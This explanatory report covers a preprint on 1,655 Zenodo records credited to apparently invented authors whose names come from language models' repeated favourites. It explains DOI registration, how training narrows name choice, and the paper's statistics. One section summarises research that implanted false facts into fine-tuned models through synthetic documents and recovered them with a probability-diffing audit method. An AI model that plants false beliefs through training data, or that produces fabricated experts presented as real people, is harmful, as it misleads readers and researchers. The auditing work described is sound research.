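# The 1,655 academic records credited to apparently fictitious, AI-generated authors

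## What the study reported, and the terms needed to read it

In June 2026, Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung posted *The Ghost Couple*, a paper reporting 1,655 records credited to academic authors who appear never to have existed. Brzozowski works at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, and Chung works both there and at the University of Warsaw. The records are on Zenodo, an open research repository operated by CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. They name academic journals that do not seem to exist, and their publication dates are years earlier than their upload dates. Brzozowski and Chung connect the authorship to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models tend to produce the same few names whenever a user asks for a made-up expert. The paper is a preprint, which means it was made public before peer review.

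The figure 1,655 counts records, not invented people. A record is one entry in a repository, with a title, a list of authors, dates and other details, and usually an attached file. Some names appear on many records. Elena Vasquez appears on 77, Liam Chen on 74, Sofia Jensen on 48, Sofia Rodriguez on 40 and Julian Styles on 39. Eight Italian-sounding names, including Giulia Esposito and Alessandro Bianchi, appear on exactly 17 each. Together, these thirteen names fill 414 places in the author lists. Brzozowski and Chung do not say how many different names the collection contains, so the number of supposed people is unknown.

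The word "appear" is needed because, as Brzozowski and Chung concede, some of the names might still belong to real researchers. They point out that real people called Elena Vasquez exist, so the name alone proves nothing. In the cases they document, they looked for a person with that name working in that field at that institution and found nobody. Of the thirteen names above, only Elena Vasquez is what the rest of this account calls a ghost name, an invented personal name that a language model produces unusually often. The other twelve did not stand out when Brzozowski and Chung tested the models. A record can be among the 1,655 without a known ghost name on it, because they searched Zenodo for two journal titles and not for authors.

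### From upload to working DOI

A repository is an online archive where researchers leave papers, data and software for others to find and cite. The repository Zenodo opened in May 2013, at first for research funded by the European Commission, and according to *About Zenodo* it soon took in work from all over the world and every discipline. A typical entry is Queensland University of Technology's *QUT Position Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research* (2024), a short PDF posted that April.

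A depositor starts with an empty form, adds the file, and then fills in the metadata, the descriptive fields that the public sees alongside the document. Zenodo's guide *Create new upload* explains each field. For "creators", the site's word for authors, the depositor can look people up in ORCID, a registry that gives researchers personal identification numbers, or type names in. Zenodo validates an ORCID number if the depositor enters one, but doesn't require one. The Queensland record lists only the university as its creator, which Zenodo allows.

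Depositors also enter the publication date themselves. The form defaults to the day they began the draft, but the field is meant to hold the date the work first became public, so someone who uploads a 2021 article in 2026 should enter 2021. An old date on a new record is therefore normal. It is false only if nothing was published on that date, which is why much of the Zenodo case depends on whether the journals exist.

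When a depositor publishes a record, Zenodo registers a DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to the document's page. The Queensland statement has the DOI 10.5281/zenodo.10971910. The first part identifies Zenodo, and the final number identifies the record. Entering the code on the DOI system's website opens the record, as *What is a DOI* explains. A depositor can reserve the code earlier to print it inside the PDF, but it does not work until the record is published. After publication, the depositor can change the metadata at any time and the files for 45 days, but can no longer delete the record.

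No peer reviewer reads the file during this process. Zenodo states in *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* that it does not assess the correctness or quality of submissions and leaves that work to reviewers and expert communities. It does count fake publishing, and AI-generated papers with no verifiable research behind them, as misuse of the site. A script can also replace filling in the form by hand. *REST API*, Zenodo's documentation for programmers, describes the four requests it would send: create an empty deposit, add the file, add the metadata, and publish.

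| Field | Who supplies it | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Depositor | Required |
| Creators | Depositor | Required; a typed name is enough |
| Publication date | Depositor | Current date unless the depositor changes it |
| Journal title, volume, issue | Depositor | Optional text |
| Related identifiers, such as the DOI of a publisher's version | Depositor | Optional |
| Record number | Zenodo's server | Forms the end of the DOI |
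| Times of creation and last change | Zenodo's server | |
| DOI | Zenodo's server | Unless the depositor enters an existing one |
| Date of DOI registration | DataCite's system | |

DataCite, in the last row, is the agency with which Zenodo registers its DOIs. It stores both the typed date and the automatic one, under names that are easy to confuse. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains that "registered" is the day the DOI went live, while "published" is copied from the submitted metadata. To find out how old a Zenodo record really is, a reader has to check the "registered" date. The typed dates in the 1,655 records fall between 2020 and 2023, but Brzozowski and Chung found that 99% of the records were registered in March or April 2026.

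Several agencies register DOIs, and the other one that matters here is Crossref. It has more than 23,000 member organisations and about 170 million research objects in its database, according to Korzec's *Scholarly records in Crossref*. Crossref's *DataCite* describes the two agencies as serving different groups with overlapping missions. DataCite's *Who to join?* advises organisations with an editorial process for selecting and correcting what they publish to look at Crossref, and says those that take deposits, such as university repositories, fit better with DataCite. A journal article therefore normally has a Crossref DOI. If a Zenodo record with a DataCite DOI is labelled as a journal article, the DOI shows only that somebody deposited a file and typed in a journal's name.

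A website can also print a fake DOI, a string in the right format that no agency has registered. Crossref's *Membership operations* recommends testing a DOI by copying it as a link into a new browser tab and seeing whether it leads to an article. The DOIs of the 1,655 records are genuine and active. Counting them would not give the number of records, however, because Zenodo registers two DOIs when someone first publishes an upload, one for that version and one for all versions together, as *What is DOI versioning?* explains. The 1,655 records therefore probably have about 3,300 DOIs.

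### Four kinds of false or missing authorship

Brzozowski and Chung call the Zenodo records "ghost-authored". The phrase is a little unfortunate, because in academic publishing "ghost author" already meant a real contributor whose name the paper leaves out, such as a professional writer whom a company pays to draft an article that an academic then signs. The Zenodo records instead list authors who appear not to exist, and "ghost author" has that meaning from here on.

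Impersonation is a separate offence, in which someone puts a real researcher's name on a paper that the researcher did not write, perhaps to borrow their reputation. The victim can discover the paper and complain, and a journal or repository can ask the victim whether the authorship is genuine. Neither is possible when the author is invented. The two can be hard to tell apart, because some of the names on Zenodo may belong to real scientists. If one of those scientists works in the field and at the institution given in a record, that record would have to count as either impersonation or a real paper that Brzozowski and Chung misjudged.

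Some papers openly list an AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as an author. Zenodo prohibits this. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* states that an author must be accountable for the work and able to consent to its publication, and that a tool is neither. It adds that the Committee on Publication Ethics and the major scholarly publishers hold the same view. A reader who sees ChatGPT in the author list knows that a machine was involved, but a record credited to Elena Vasquez gives no such sign. A ban on AI tools as authors does not prevent such records, because the creators field contains an ordinary human name. The same policy makes the depositor and the listed creators responsible for any errors that an AI tool introduces, so if the creators are invented, only the depositor can be held responsible.

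### The press coverage

Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reported the study on 27 August for the technology site 404 Media, and spoke to Brzozowski. Maiberg had already come across one of the names, Elena Vasquez. Earlier that month he had written about Research Gold, a company that presented entirely AI-generated medical research as human work. The company listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist, and removed her from its site after the story came out. Brzozowski gave an example from outside science. After US Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in January 2026, a false rumour spread on Facebook that he had lost his job over misconduct. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the rumour relied on a statement from an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", who, Maiberg writes, does not exist.

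One of the study's ideas is that a name can reveal which model wrote a text. Elena Vasquez was particularly common in the output of Claude Sonnet 4, so a paper with that name on it is likely to come from that model. Brzozowski also told Maiberg that this might not stay accurate for long. Text with these names is now all over the web, and developers of every model collect text from the web for training data.

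The article is less reliable on the Zenodo records. Maiberg writes that Brzozowski searched academic databases for the known names, then immediately describes the 1,655 records, so readers will assume Brzozowski found them by searching for those names. A long quotation from the preprint then moves from the records' DOIs to ghost names that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two search engines for academic papers, index without verification. Those names are on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and elsewhere. Maiberg does not mention that Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records as of May 2026. The article also makes smaller mistakes, misspelling Brzozowski's surname and changing Amara Okafor, one of the names that Claude models produce, to "Elena Amara Okafor".

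In Argentina, La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) followed on 1 September. The subheading correctly gives the count as 1,655 "registros" (records) and says that the authors "serían ficticios", a verb form that marks the fiction as reported but not yet established. Grupo de Diarios América (2026), an alliance of Latin American newspapers, carried the article under the same title. The article never mentions Zenodo. It says that the false records reached DataCite, which sounds like another barrier they had passed, but Zenodo registers a DOI there for practically everything its users publish.

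La Nación also cited a study in *The Lancet* on a different problem, fabricated references. The study found at least one in roughly one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, and in one of every 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Joubert and Riedlinger, in *Integrity under pressure*, use the term "ghost references" for such AI-generated citations to works that do not exist. Ghost references can appear in papers by real people, whereas Brzozowski and Chung report that the Zenodo papers with invented authors cite real work. The *Lancet* figures therefore do not measure how common ghost authors are.

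Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, put the story first in the headline of its weekly list of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), on 5 September. Maiberg's headline had quotation marks around "ghosts", but Retraction Watch put them around "contaminating" instead. "Contaminating" is the more doubtful word, because Brzozowski and Chung themselves write that the contamination "has not yet propagated".

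## Why language models repeat the same invented names

Research Gold's website, the false rumour about Alex Pretti and 77 Zenodo records all used the name Elena Vasquez. The people responsible could easily have arrived at it independently if each had a language model make up an expert and kept the name it supplied. Because the name is plausible, the repetition is noticeable only when someone compares many answers. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes the same pattern in plots. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a Franz Kafka short story, and any one of them could seem original, but the same plot elements kept recurring, as did the word "bakery".

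### How a model produces a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer can often change. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities the model learned in training without adjusting them. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens and higher ones shrink them, but the tokens' ranking from most to least likely stays the same.

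The first name is already part of the text when the model chooses a surname, so it affects the scores of the possible surnames. Jochen Voss noticed that Claude kept producing his own surname, so he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the name of a spaceship pilot 100 times and published the counts in *AI Names*. The first name was Kira in 66 of the answers, and 31 of those were Kira Voss. It was Zara in nine answers, of which five were Zara Kincaid and none were Zara Voss. The character's role also affects the name. All 100 requests for a software developer produced Marcus Chen, while no name came up more than 11 times for "the protagonist".

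An example with made-up numbers shows how a mild preference grows. Suppose a model has only three first names to choose from: Elena, with a probability of 40%, and Sarah and Maria, with 30% each. Each first name has three possible surnames, one with a probability of 50% and two with 25% each. The most likely surname is Vasquez after Elena and Chen after Sarah. Multiplying the first-name and surname probabilities gives 20% for Elena Vasquez and 15% for Sarah Chen. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.25 raises them to the fourth power instead.

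| Temperature | Elena | Vasquez, after Elena | Elena Vasquez | Sarah Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 41% | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 67% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 89% | 54% | 17% |

At the lowest temperature, one of the nine possible names fills more than half of the answers, although it started only slightly ahead.

Low temperature does not explain the ghost names, however. Brzozowski and Chung ran their tests at a temperature of 1 and still got the same names repeatedly, so the repetition must come from the probabilities that the models learned. Raising the temperature is also a poor remedy. If a model gives one name a probability of 99.9% and the only alternative 0.1%, it still produces the first name 97% of the time at a temperature of 2, and the rest of the text becomes more erratic too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*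 (2026) reports that neither raising the temperature nor telling models to avoid certain content did much to vary their stories.

### How later training narrows the range

Developers train a language model in stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text, so its probabilities roughly follow what people have written. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. The last stage, preference training, uses judgements about which of two answers is better and has two common forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the judgements to build a separate scoring model, which then guides the training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

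Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines it as over-concentration on the dominant patterns in the training data. Several studies blame preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews a study by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After this training, repeated answers to the same question all meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of that agreement is welcome because a question of fact has few right answers, but the same narrowing makes little sense when a model is asked to make up a scientist, since thousands of answers would be acceptable.

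One likely cause is typicality bias, the tendency of human annotators to favour familiar-sounding text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to choose the answer that the pre-trained model gave a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Collecting more judgements does not help, because the new judgements have the same bias.

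A short calculation shows that this bias alone can create a favourite. Preference training usually balances a reward for answers that annotators like against a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities. Suppose several answers are equally good, but the annotators' taste for the familiar adds $a \log p_{\text{old}}$ to the reward for each one, and the penalty has a weight of $b$. The best balance is then

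$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}^{\,1+a/b}$$

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the training favors the most likely whole answers, just as a low temperature favors the most likely single tokens. If $a$ is three times $b$, the exponent is 4, and the model in the example would produce Elena Vasquez 54% of the time at a temperature of 1. Real training is more complicated, and nobody has published the values of $a$ and $b$ for the models that produce ghost names.

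The evidence that fine-tuning in general narrows a model's output is weaker. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to do so. Depending on the model and the data, the output can be more varied than the text the model is meant to imitate.

Models from different companies also write similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* compared human stories from a Reddit forum with stories that models wrote from the same prompts. Annotators compared each story with two others and picked the closer match. They overwhelmingly found the machine-written stories more like one another than the human ones were, even across model families. Stories by the same model were the most alike.

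### Elias Thorne and the lighthouse

The best-documented repeated character is Elias Thorne, a lighthouse keeper. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reported that he was turning up in chatbot stories, self-published books, YouTube videos and fake news sites. Daniel May, a software engineer, had noticed that Google searches for the name were rare before late 2025 and jumped in early 2026. He asked Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini for a story, and they often began with similar tales of lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

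The article drew on a larger experiment at Cornell University. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of the request "write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Hamilton and Mimno counted first names only, so these figures don't show how often Elias's surname was Thorne.

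The models differed in the names they used, although 404 Media repeated the researchers' statement that there was little difference between them. That statement does hold for their use of the lighthouse. Elias came overwhelmingly from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mara from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and Elara from OLMo, a model made by the Allen Institute for AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly used any of the three names, although it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

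The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the names. They compared the data with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The figures below are occurrences per million words.

| Name | Novels | Fiction in OLMo's pre-training data | Fiction in its later training data | Stories OLMo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
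| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |

None of these names is common in novels or on the web. They are more frequent in the stories used to train OLMo after pre-training, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. Elara was never dominant in any of the training data, so its repetition does not fit well with a definition of mode collapse that depends on dominant patterns in that data.

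The last two columns fit the idea that training exaggerates small differences. Elara was about twice as common as Elias in the later training data and more than seven times as common in OLMo's own stories. Elias was 2.4 times as common as Mara in the data and over ten times as common in the stories. An exponent of about 2.7 in the formula above would roughly reproduce both ratios in the stories. Three names are far too few to establish a rule, but the order stayed the same and the gaps grew, as the formula predicts.

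The 11 words were also more common in the data for the later stages. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Where the data contained a preferred and a rejected answer, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. Checking whether Elias is rarer in the rejected answers would test the annotators' influence more directly.

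*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* overstates Hamilton and Mimno's result when it credits them with tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents. They did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouse disappeared, and they couldn't inspect the data behind Claude, Gemini or GPT.

Hamilton and Mimno guess that so few stories had so much influence because of what models were trained to avoid. Much of the other fiction in the later training data was fan fiction, crude humour or adult content, so training a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material might have left harmless lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne* repeated this guess and the suggestion that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, might be a shared source. WildChat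 and datasets based on it supplied most of the stories, but only 2.6% of those contained one of the 11 words, a lower share than in the DPO data.

### Rival accounts of the names

Before the Cornell study, several writers had proposed origins for particular names. Guillaume Laforge, whose 2025 blog post Brzozowski and Chung summarise, attributed them to fiction being over-represented in training data. He found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions within science-fiction datasets on Kaggle, a site where people share data. But 26 descriptions are a tiny part of any large model's training data, and if a language model wrote some of them, they would be a result of the habit rather than its cause. Brzozowski and Chung add that Laforge did not find "Aris Thorne" as a fixed combination, which is the form that Gemini produces. Hamilton and Mimno's counts are compatible with a narrower version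 of his idea, in which the names are over-represented in the small datasets used late in training but not in the training data as a whole.

In his newsletter Read Max, Max Read considered video games as a possible source of the name Elara Voss. He could not find a real person in the United States with that name, or a character with it in any book published before 2023. The earliest example he found online was an August 2023 post about a physicist and AI researcher called Dr. Elara Voss. World of Warcraft has a character named Lilian Voss, and Star Wars: The Old Republic has an Elara Dorne. Fans have written a great deal about both games, and models train on that text. Read also cited people who had examined the internals of Gemma, a small Google model, and found that its handling of character names was closely linked to text about World of Warcraft.

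This could explain how "Voss" became available as a surname for spaceship captains. It explains "Elara" less well, since Hamilton and Mimno found that name only about once per million words in the fiction from OLMo's pre-training data. Games also have thousands of other characters whose names never caught on. Read's explanation for the similarity between models is more convincing. He says companies train on nearly the same public text, smooth out their models in similar ways, and probably train on one another's output. He expected the next generation of models to drop Elara Voss. By April 2026, "Elara" was rare in the stories from Claude, Gemini and GPT, but OLMo still used it constantly.

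Laura Wattenberg, an expert on baby names, made Elara her Name of the Year for 2025. VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* quotes her description of it as "an extremely rare name in the human world" and a hit in the world of AI. According to Brzozowski and Chung, she explains this by the name's sound. Parents seem to have liked the name before chatbots began using it. Nameberry lists 32 American girls named Elara in 2015 and 175 in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and then 275 in 2025. But a text model does not hear names, so sound can affect its output only through people, either the writers who named their characters or the annotators who chose between answers. Sound also doesn't explain why a model would use Elara rather than one of the many other soft, vowel-heavy names, and it does little to explain Marcus Chen.

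Michael Wagner wrote about Dr. Sarah Chen, whom Claude kept presenting as an example of a professional. Brzozowski and Chung report that he attributed this to RLHF and "token efficiency", which presumably means that a model can write a short, common name in very few tokens. The efficiency argument is weaker, because John Smith would take no more tokens than Sarah Chen, and rare names like Elara probably take more. Research on lost diversity supports the RLHF explanation much better, but RLHF only explains why a model repeats one name, not why it repeats that particular name.

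Most plausibly, training text supplies a pool of candidate names, with games and human taste contributing to it, and preference training then increases the small leads some names have over others. No one has traced the name Elena Vasquez in this way. The Cornell experiment used prompts for stories, not academic experts, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data. This explanation also leaves out models' tendency to produce certain names together, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, which Brzozowski and Chung consider important.

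### How Elena Rodriguez led to the ghost names

Brzozowski and Chung came across the repeated names while working with two colleagues on a way to find out what a model had been taught without seeing the training data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, contrastive decoding diffing. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model, the version from before the fine-tuning, and needs only the probabilities each model gives to the next token.

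They first remove the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model simply continues a text and doesn't try to answer a user. Then they start it with almost nothing: an empty string, or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It". An opening this vague could lead anywhere, which gives the fine-tuning plenty of room to influence what comes next. At every step they combine the two models' probabilities:

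$$\log p_{\text{CDD}} \propto (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}} - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}$$

In this formula, $p_{\text{ft}}$ comes from the fine-tuned model, $p_{\text{base}}$ comes from the base model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method exaggerates the difference between them. With their usual setting of $\beta = 1$, the result is proportional to $p_{\text{ft}}^2 / p_{\text{base}}$. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Elena" and "John" 20% each, while the base model gives them 2% and 20%. Elena then scores 2 and John 0.2, so the method picks Elena ten times as often. Dividing by a very small number could produce nonsense, so a cut-off excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token.

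The basic technique is older. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that engineers make text less generic with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested their version on 20 fine-tuned models from other researchers, who had trained four models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, separately on five sets of documents. Claude had written the documents, which were full of false facts. One set recommended baking cakes at 450°F, and another reported that Kansas voters had approved an abortion amendment that they in fact rejected. The method produced 50 texts from each model, a second AI summarised them, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5 for how many specific false facts it contained. The average score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models. An earlier method that needs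 full access to a model's internal workings averaged 2.42 and usually identified only the general topic.

The recovered texts also contained a name that no one had meant to plant, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a cake researcher in one set, chair of a drug-approval committee in another, and elsewhere a technology executive, a political researcher and an expert on Roman concrete. Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents and found her name there too.

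| Subject of the documents | Training documents that name her | Recovered texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug for ALS | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| "Ignore below" comments in software | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For four of the five subjects, Claude reused the same invented expert, the models learned her name along with the false facts, and the method recovered it. The method also recovered other habits of Claude's, including a Dr. Michael Chen and the figure 47%, which appeared in texts on three unrelated subjects.

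The cake documents are an exception, because Elena Rodriguez was in one out of every 200 of them but in about half of the recovered texts. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that different versions of Claude may have written and revised the documents, but they could not confirm this from the published files. It is also hard to tell from these files which Claude model invented her. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* attributes her to Claude Sonnet, but a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had revised all five sets.

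Apart from the cakes, she appeared in the recovered texts about as often as in the training documents, or less often, even though the method exaggerates what a model has learned. OLMo, by contrast, used "Elara" about 60 times as often as the name appeared in the stories in its later training data. The 20 models had learned from documents alone, with no preference training on them, whereas OLMo had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but it is consistent with the idea that preference training turns a recurring name into a dominant one.

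Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for Elena Rodriguez and found invented experts like her throughout it. Claude's usual choice had meanwhile shifted to Elena Vasquez, and one version, Claude Opus 4, produced both names. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* overstates the connection when it describes the 1,655 Zenodo records as traceable to a character recovered from a model's probabilities. The characters it recovered were Elena Rodriguez and Michael Chen, and Brzozowski and Chung name neither of them among the most frequent Zenodo authors. They identified Elena Vasquez as a ghost name by questioning Claude directly.

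## How the researchers tested which names each model prefers

Brzozowski and Chung identified the ghost names by asking language models to invent experts and counting the names in the answers. The results clearly show that some models use certain names unusually often, and that these names differ from one company's models to another's. The paper also claims that certain names, above all Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, belong together as a pair, and that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, deliberately suppressed them in later versions of the model. Both of these claims are harder to establish.

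### The prompts and the counting

The researchers tested nine checkpoints (fixed, dated versions) of Claude, ranging from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May 2025, to Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The only Google model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is unclear how many versions of OpenAI's GPT they tested, because the paper's main text gives ten and its appendix lists eleven. The appendix may include one version twice, since it lists an undated "gpt-4o" alongside three dated versions of the same model.

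The researchers used 30 prompts for a single invented expert, 30 for two and 30 for three. The single-person prompts varied the field and the type of text, as in "Write a short bio for a fictional materials scientist" and "What's a realistic name for a fictional computer scientist?" The pair prompts included "What would two fictional co-authors of a landmark paper be named?" and "Invent a male and female scientist duo for a sci-fi story." The trio prompts were mostly the pair prompts, reworded for three people. Claude and Gemini received all 90. Every GPT version received the single-person prompts, but only five received the pair prompts and none received the trio prompts.

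Brzozowski and Chung sent the prompts through each company's API, the interface that programs use to reach a model, at a temperature of 1. They limited answers to 800 tokens, or 500 for Gemini, and switched off Gemini's optional reasoning step. A program then searched the answers for names. It picked up whatever followed "Dr.", as well as any two neighbouring words that each had a capital letter and at least two lower-case letters. The second rule also catches phrases like "Marine Biology", which the researchers could recognise when they checked the lists by hand, and it misses people with very short surnames, such as Li or Wu.

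For the published figures, the program searched for nine names. It ignored capitalisation but otherwise required an exact match, so it didn't count "Dr. Vasquez" without a first name, "Elena Vásquez" with an accent, or an Elena with any other surname.

Each model answered 30 different prompts once, so a rate of 23% means that a name appeared in the answers to seven of the 30 prompts. The rate for any particular request can be very different. In Voss's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model named every software developer Marcus Chen but gave that name to only one of the 100 protagonists. The name did not appear in the 30 single-person answers that Brzozowski and Chung collected from the same model. A different set of 30 prompts could therefore have produced quite different percentages.

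### The favourites of each model

The table gives the results for the single-person prompts. The range beside each Elena Vasquez figure is a 95% confidence interval, which covers the underlying rates reasonably compatible with 30 answers. The paper gives no intervals, so these were calculated for this report by the Wilson method.

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez | Range | Elena Rodriguez | Marcus Chen | Sarah Chen |
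|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66% | 49–81% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30% | 17–48% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16% | 7–34% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6% | 2–21% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23% | 12–41% | 0% | 6% | 13% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30% | 17–48% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 23% | 12–41% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
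| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 6% | 2–21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 10% | 3–26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges are wide, so most of the small differences between versions may be due to chance, but the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 is far too large for that. Even 10% is high for a model that could have chosen almost any name.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Part of this is rounding, since Brzozowski and Chung give 20 answers out of 30 (66.7%) as 66% in one table and 67% in another. But they also put Sonnet 4's rate at 73%, or 22 answers out of 30, which must come from a different count or a different run. A second run is possible, because the main text dates all the tests to March 2026 but the appendix adds a round of single-person prompts in May. Neither date explains the results for pair prompts on Opus 4.7, since the May round used single-person prompts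 and Anthropic's *System Prompts* dates the instructions for that model's public launch to 16 April. These discrepancies don't change the broad result, since a difference of two answers is well within chance.

More importantly, Brzozowski and Chung mistakenly describe the decline of the name Elena Vasquez as monotonic, meaning that its rate never rises from one version to the next. In their table, the rate drops to 6% in Sonnet 4.5, then rises to 23% in Haiku 4.5 and 30% in Opus 4.5.

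The other two companies' models favoured different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne in 93% of the single-person answers, a higher rate than any Claude version reached with any name. Among the GPT versions, the most frequent ghost name was Elara Voss, at 23%. That is the highest rate from any one GPT version, which the paper doesn't identify. Claude's headline figures are also the highest from any one version, and taking the highest of nine or ten results tends to overstate how common a name is. Gemini's 93% doesn't have this problem because the test included only one Google model.

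These results cast doubt on the idea, which Maiberg reported, that Elena Vasquez's name on a paper indicates that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it. In the single-person test, 20 of the 64 answers containing her name (31%) came from Sonnet 4. If people used all nine Claude versions equally often for requests like these, a text with her name would be more likely to come from one of the other eight. The inference works only if people used Sonnet 4 for this writing much more than the others. Her name is probably better evidence for Claude in general, although Brzozowski and Chung do not publish how often Gemini and GPT use it.

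### Whether Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are a couple

The paper's title refers to a couple, and according to its abstract, some names appear together at rates that "far exceed chance". The main example is Claude Sonnet 4, which used both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers to the pair prompts. By Sonnet 4.6 this had fallen to 0%. Both figures are uncertain because each is based on only 30 answers. Seven out of 30 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 12% to 41%, and none out of 30 with a rate as high as 11%.

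Brzozowski and Chung do not calculate what chance would produce, but their figures are sufficient to do so. If the two names had no connection, the share of answers containing both would be the product of their separate shares:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{Elena Vasquez}) \times P(\text{Marcus Chen})$$

Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of Sonnet 4's pair answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. The two names appeared together in seven of the 30 answers, compared with the 5.4 (18%) expected if they were chosen independently.

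An exact test shows how surprising the extra answers are. Eighteen of the 30 answers mention Elena Vasquez. Imagine scattering nine mentions of Marcus Chen over the 30 answers at random, with no more than one in each. The probability that exactly $k$ of them fall in an answer with Elena Vasquez is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{18}{k}\binom{12}{9-k}}{\binom{30}{9}}$$

Adding up the results for $k$ = 7, 8 and 9 gives 0.19, so two unrelated names would appear together at least this often almost one time in five. The best-known figure for the pair is therefore poor evidence that the two names are linked.

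The other Claude versions provide better evidence. The next table applies the same calculation, which is not in the paper, to all nine. Each count is the number of answers out of 30.

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both, expected by chance | Both, observed | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 18 | 9 | 5.4 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 8 | 2.9 | 6 | 0.015 |
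| Opus 4.1 | 7 | 6 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.005 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 1.9 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
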